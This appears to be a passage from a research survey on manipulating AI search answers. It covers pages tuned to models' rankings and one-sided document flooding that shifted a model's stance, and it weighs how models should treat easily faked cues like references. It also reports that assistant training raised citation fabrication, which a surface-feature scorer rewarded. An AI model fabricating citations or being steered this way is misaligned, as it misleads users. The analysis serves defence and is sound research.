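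Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, read the same text without web access and ranked the tuned version last on average, most often preferring the template text. The lack of web access is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Kimi also read the text without it and ranked the tuned version first for more than half of the brands. Tuning a page for one model may therefore make it less attractive to another.

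All five rewrites beat the template text on average on all three engines, but the template was easy to beat. The methods also rewrote the customer reviews on each page, which an honest seller could not do. The method that added statistics put numbers that the specifications did not support in all 80 of its product descriptions, yet it was the most effective for only 10% of brands on ChatGPT.

Kong and colleagues gave the engines either the pages' URLs or the URL of a page that linked to them, so their results apply to pages an engine has already found.

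### True but one-sided pages

An author can also influence answers without saying anything false, by supplying more pages for one side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested this with 210 questions on 42 disputed topics. They added 588 documents that each argued for only one side to a collection of about 52,000. Two people checked 252 of the added documents and judged all 252 to be one-sided and supported by their sources.

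For each question, the system retrieved five documents and Claude Opus 4.8 answered from them. Another model scored each answer +1 for supporting the proposal, −1 for opposing it and 0 for being neutral. The table shows the average scores. The first column shows what share of the collection's documents arguing about each topic were added, averaged over topics.

| Share of added documents | All added documents in favour | All added documents against |
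|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A score of +0.373 could mean that 50 of 100 answers were in favour, 37 neutral and 13 against. Any leaning the model already had would shift both columns in the same direction, so the gap between them is the best measure of the documents' effect. That gap grew from 0.24 to 0.70. At the highest share, four models from other developers also moved towards the side with more documents.

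The 18.9% share amounted to seven added documents per topic, while the model received only five documents per question. The added documents could therefore have filled the whole input if the search ranked them highly. The model was also instructed to answer only from the documents, so it had little basis for rejecting their claims. On the open web, an author would have to get several pages ranked above many more competitors.

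Yang and colleagues undid most of the shift by changing which documents the model received. At the highest share, they gave the model two documents from each side and one neutral document, and told it to weigh both sides equally. This brought the scores to +0.024 and +0.019, compared with +0.256 and −0.291 with the instruction alone. The model could hardly weigh arguments that the search had not supplied. Checking facts would not help either, because the individual claims were supported.

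### What works, and at which stage

The table compares preferences found in the laboratory with the evidence on whether page authors can exploit them in live engines.

| Preference | Stage | Can authors exploit it in live engines? |
|---|---|---|
| Close match with the question | retrieval | probably, though the live evidence is observational |
| Early place in the input | use | only by ranking higher in the engine's own search, and not in every model |
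| Text tuned to models' rankings | use | yes, in ChatGPT and Grok, once the engine has opened the page |
| FAQ blocks, author boxes and markup | retrieval and use | no reliable gain |
| Prices and recent dates | use | untested, but strong when a model compares two reviews |
| Question prefixes and source labels | belief | untested |
| More pages for one side | belief | untested, but effective in a controlled collection |

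Matching the page's text to the question is the best-supported strategy, but mainly because it helps a search find the page. Chen and Koudas counted citations, so it is still unknown whether matching also makes a live engine believe the page. Kong and colleagues came closer to measuring belief because they studied product recommendations, and an engine that recommends a product has accepted the page's case for it. But their pages did not contradict each other on facts the way two articles on aspartame do.

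Evidence for lasting gains is weaker still. Martinez found no technique that had a stable effect across engines, either on whether searches find a page or on what users do afterwards. In one study he reviews, visits from ChatGPT to a website with optimized pages grew 5.7-fold, but visits to its unchanged pages also grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular. The researchers estimated that optimization multiplied visits by 1.82, but they repeated the analysis with false starting dates and found that chance could plausibly have produced an effect that large (p = 0.16).

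## Should models trust cues that are cheap to fake?

A page's author can add a list of references in seconds, and a model that trusts pages with references will then trust that page more. One response is to have models give no weight to reliability cues that are so easy to add. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A cue such as a list of references goes with reliability at present.
2. Adding the cue costs an author very little.
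3. Authors add whatever models reward.
4. The cue therefore spreads to unreliable pages, and its link with reliability fades.

Whether a model should then ignore the cue depends on how far the link fades.

### What a cue is worth

The likelihood ratio compares how common a cue is on reliable and unreliable pages:

> likelihood ratio = share of reliable pages with the cue / share of unreliable pages with the cue
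>
> odds that a page with the cue is reliable = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose 60% of reliable pages and 20% of unreliable ones cite references, a ratio of 3. If a page was as likely to be reliable as not, references raise its odds of being reliable from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Now suppose people who write unreliable pages learn that references are persuasive, and the share of those pages that cite some rises to 50%. The ratio falls to 60/50 = 1.2, and references raise the probability only to 1.2/2.2, or about 55%.

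The absence of a cue also becomes less informative. At first, 40% of reliable pages and 80% of unreliable ones have no references, so missing references have a ratio of 40/80 = 0.5 and lower the probability that a page is reliable from 50% to 33%. Once half of the unreliable pages cite something, the ratio rises to 40/50 = 0.8 and the probability falls only to 44%.

Both effects matter when two pages disagree. Suppose exactly one of them is reliable and only one cites references. The odds that the page with references is the reliable one start at 3/0.5 = 6 to 1, or 86%, and fall to 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The cue is still somewhat informative, so a model could keep using it with the new figures. If it used the old ones, it would assign the page with references an 86% probability of being reliable instead of 60%.

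Reliable authors may also add references in response. If 90% of their pages cite references, the ratio recovers to 90/50 = 1.8. But the absence of references now has a ratio of 10/50 = 0.2, which lowers the probability that a page is reliable to 17%. Missing references would then count against a page more than they did before anyone faked the cue, so models would place less trust in the few reliable pages without them.

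### Do the cues go with reliability now?

Many cues that are easy to fake help identify misinformation in older collections of news. *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023) used a version of Llama 2 to look for 19 warning signs in political and celebrity news. Twelve of the signs, including missing citations, missing evidence and sensational language, were associated with misinformation in all four datasets. Combining the model's 19 answers also identified misinformation better than asking it directly whether an article contained any (an average score of 0.78 instead of 0.57, where 1 is perfect).

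Some of that association may come from the model's prior knowledge that a story is false, which may make the model more likely to answer that it lacks evidence. The articles' writers also had no reason to write for a language model. The system missed about a third of the misinformation, and the articles it missed showed 0.9 warning signs on average, compared with 7.6 in those it caught. Someone could therefore evade the system by writing more like a newspaper.

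*Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020) tested four signals, including clickbait titles and emotional language, on 50 articles and found only poor to moderate correlations with experts' credibility ratings. A ratio of 3 may therefore be too high for some cues even before anyone fakes them.

### What a reference costs

Language models produce plausible references without any research. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that most responses contained a reference to a paper that no index lists. Five models released in 2026 did better, but 35.3% of their responses were still fabricated. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes some references that combine real surnames from the right field into author lists that match no paper, and others that nearly repeat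 the title of a real paper. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) calls fabricated citations nearly indistinguishable from genuine ones unless someone looks them up.

An author who intends to deceive, unlike those models, could even more easily copy real references that have nothing to do with the claim.

A model that counts references without checking them will reward fabricated citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The study used it to compare answers from base models with those from the same models after the training that turns them into assistants. That training had raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%, yet the scoring model scored the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time because of the number of citations.

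### Do authors respond, and does the link fade?

People already rewrite pages for AI search engines, but they will add a particular cue only if it helps their pages. It is unclear whether references do, since adding them gave pages more space in AI answers but did not raise win rates in Wan and colleagues' experiments. If models give references no weight, nobody has a reason to fake them to influence models, and they may stay informative. Developers would then be tempted to start using them as a cue again.

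*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) describes experiments in which people found news articles with explicit citations more credible. Writers may therefore add references to persuade human readers, regardless of how models treat them.

The clearest evidence that a cue can lose its link to quality comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before most workers had access to language models, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, because they predicted who would complete the job successfully. The proposals stopped predicting this once the use of language models spread. Galdin and Silbert also used an economic model fitted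 to the earlier data to simulate a market without this signal. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the same website before and after it introduced a tool that writes cover letters. Workers used the tool for only 16.8% of letters, but the correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 51.8%. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell the two kinds apart. Some of the fall may be due to GPT-4, which came out a month before the tool. Even so, workers who had tailored their letters by hand lost much of the benefit.

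The link between a cue and quality can even reverse. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI assistance, but less likely if they did. For AI-assisted preprints, complex writing would then have a likelihood ratio below 1, and a reader should count it against the paper. But the researchers identified AI assistance from word patterns in abstracts, and scientists with weaker results may have relied on AI more. A reader who can't tell which papers had AI assistance sees a mixture of the two patterns.

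In all three cases, the writers were addressing human judges, and the signal weakened because writing became easier. This supports the claim that cues lose their value when they are easy to fake, but it is little evidence of how quickly web authors would fake a cue in response to models rewarding it.

### Signals that cost the dishonest more

A cue can stay informative even when everyone knows that readers reward it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that the cue must then cost less for those who deserve the reward. In its example, less productive workers are worth a wage of 1 to an employer and more productive workers a wage of 2, but the employer can see only their education. Education y costs less productive workers y and more productive workers y/2, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else.

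> less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1
>
> more productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2

With y* = 1.5, a less productive worker would have 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 left after paying for education, so they do better to skip it and accept the wage of 1. A more productive worker would have 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 left, so they do better to study. Education therefore separates the groups, although it makes nobody more productive in this example. If education cost both groups y, both would get it when y* was below 1 and neither would when y* was above 1, so the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

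A neutral tone doesn't help distinguish true claims from false ones, because it takes the same effort to write either way. References used to be more useful, because an author who had read the research could list it with no extra work, while an author with a false claim had to find or invent support. Language models have removed most of that difference in effort, so references are now much less useful unless the reader opens them.

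*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies what a judge can do about gaming. In its first example, a school admits children from homes with many books, because this predicts success at school. Parents who know the rule can buy many books without reading them. In the general version, a "Jury" publishes a rule, and a "Contestant" changes its features if being accepted is worth the cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a change that turns rejection into acceptance is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.

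Suppose the school wants families with more than 50 books, a book costs 0.04, and the school requires 100. A family with 51 books will buy the 49 more it needs for 1.96, but a family with 50 won't buy the 50 more it needs for 2.00. The school therefore gets exactly the families it wanted. If books were free, every family could meet any requirement, and the school couldn't use the number of books to tell families apart.

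Under the stricter rule, families with 51 to 99 books have to pay to get in, even though the school wanted to admit them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost to those who deserve acceptance the social burden. A model that required ten references on every page would similarly burden a doctor who writes accurate advice in plain language.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change the number of words but would be reluctant to remove links, because spam without its link earns nothing. Their classifier beat a standard one even when gaming was slight, and a mixture of the two was often both highly accurate and resistant to gaming. The researchers simulated the spammers' responses, so the test does not show how real spammers would have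 adapted. It does suggest giving less weight to cues that are easier to fake, rather than ignoring every cue.

### Cues a model can check

Checking a cue can again make it harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one. If a model opens the references, someone making a false claim needs a real source that supports it, which someone making a true claim probably already has. The table shows how a model with web access could check some common cues.

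| Cue | Possible check | What a misleading page can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | open it and compare it with the claim | cite a real but weak study |
| Publisher's name | match it with the web address | appear on a well-known site that is wrong |
| Quoted expert | find the original statement | quote someone with a minority view |
| Publication date | look for older copies of the page | make a trivial update |
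| "Verified" | none, unless the page names who verified the claim | use the word freely |
| Neutral tone | none | adopt it at no cost |

Suppose again that 60% of reliable pages and 50% of unreliable ones cite references. When the model opens these references, they support the claim on 90% of the reliable pages that cite them but only 10% of the unreliable ones. Supporting references then appear on 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all reliable pages and 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of all unreliable ones. This ratio of 10.8 raises a 50% prior that a page is reliable to about 92%, compared with about 55% if the model doesn't open the references.

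Authors can adapt to this too. On a disputed question such as aspartame, they can usually find a real study that supports either side. If half of the unreliable pages with references cite such studies, supporting references appear on 25% of all unreliable pages. The ratio falls to 54/25 = 2.16 and the probability to 68%. The model would then have to judge how good the study is and whether others contradict it.

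### The case for using cheap cues

Some collections, such as a hospital's own guidelines or an archive of old newspapers, contain no text written to influence a language model. With the original figures of 60% and 20%, sorting an even mix of pages by whether they cite references gets (60 + 80)/2 = 70% of them right. Ignoring references leaves the model guessing, at 50%, a loss of 20 percentage points. After the gaming, sorting by references would get 55% right, so ignoring them would lose only 5 points.

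Relevance is also easy to fake, as Wan and colleagues showed with their question prefix. But a model can't ignore every cue that is easy to fake, because it needs relevance to tell that a passage about sweetener sales doesn't answer a question about cancer. It should use relevance to find passages that address the question, but not to decide which of them to believe. A model that ignored references and tone but still used relevance to choose between conflicting passages would be no harder to manipulate.

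People also rely on cues that are easy to fake, but it seems fair to expect more of a model because a trick that fools a popular one can mislead everyone who asks it that question, rather than a single reader. This gives authors a stronger reason to look for tricks that work on models.

Finally, Wan and colleagues raise the concern that users may not want a model to decide whom to trust, and they mention several alternatives. A model could summarise both sides, ask the user what they want to know, or retrieve only from a list of trusted sources. None of these avoids the problem completely. A summary of both sides gives a fabricated page as much space as a careful one, unless the model first judges which pages deserve inclusion. Asking the user helps when the query is ambiguous, as with coral snakes in Africa, but most users can't say whether a cancer study is sound. A list of trusted sources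 leaves the choice to whoever writes it and excludes good pages by unknown authors.

### Ignore, weigh or check first

These arguments leave three main policies for a reliability cue.

| Policy | Cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the cue | loses information, especially where nobody games it | authors turn to another cue that the model still uses |
| Weigh the cue | someone must keep measuring how common it is on reliable and unreliable pages | the weight goes out of date |
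| Check the cue first | more searches and slower answers | the check rejects genuine sources or accepts selective ones |

Search engines have already tried ignoring a cue that is easy to fake. Page authors could once list keywords in a tag that browsers did not display, and many filled it with irrelevant words. Google (2009) announced that its web search disregarded the tag completely, and had done so for years because of the abuse. Little was lost, since visitors never saw the tag and search engines had better evidence, such as links from other pages. References are harder to give up because they are useful to readers. It is also difficult to make a language model ignore only one cue. For example, removing an authority direction from its activations may also make it ignore good corrections.

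To weigh a cue, a model must adjust its confidence by the right amount. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions with pairs of generated evidence. Both texts in a pair contained the right answer, but one seemed more reliable because it came from a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, gave more detail, was more recent, or reported a controlled experiment instead of a witness's observation.

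The more reliable evidence significantly raised two of the three measures of confidence, the confidence that the models stated (p = 0.015) and the confidence estimated from repeated answers (p = 0.038). It did not raise the probability the models assigned to their answers. When the models stated their confidence, they were sometimes more accurate with the less reputable source or the less detailed text, so the extra confidence was misplaced in those cases.

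Kim and colleagues also tried evidence that reached the right answer for a bad reason, such as a guess or a vague memory. On the science questions, GPT-3.5 was right 67% of the time without evidence, 84% with sound evidence and 85% with a lucky guess, so it used the answer even when the reason was poor. On arithmetic problems, where the bad reason was a faulty calculation, GPT-4o was more selective. It got 24% right without evidence, 97% with a sound solution and 54% with a faulty one that ended in the right number. GPT-3.5 still got 84% right with the faulty solution. Perhaps GPT-4o could check the calculation but not someone's memory.

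These results show that the two models could respond to signs of reliability, but not that they could resist faked ones. The reputable sources and controlled experiments existed only as descriptions that another model had written, and such descriptions are easy to fake. The evidence in the comparison of strong and weak texts also never supported a wrong answer, and both models are now old. To test whether current models weigh a cue properly, researchers could tell them how common it is among reliable and unreliable pages, then check whether their confidence falls from 75% to 55% when those figures change.

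Checking first avoids the need for up-to-date ratios, but the check can fail. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to check whether cited works existed. When its searches worked badly, it failed to confirm real works, which made fabrication look more common than it was. A search assistant with the same fault would treat old books, paywalled articles and research in less common languages as suspect. Access to the right database doesn't prevent errors either. Naboulsi cites a study in which legal research tools that search case law still gave fabricated material in 17% to 33% of cases.

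If checking takes too many resources, a system may turn to cues that are harder to fake, as employers on Freelancer.com did. After the cover-letter tool appeared, the correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score from past jobs rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. A search assistant that relied on well-known publishers would likewise put a new website at a disadvantage, even if the new site had better evidence.

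How a model should treat a cue depends on the cue and the collection. Weighing cues makes sense in a closed archive, where the ratios can stay stable for years. On the open web, a model should open the references that support a disputed answer and give little or no weight to neutral tone or the word "verified".
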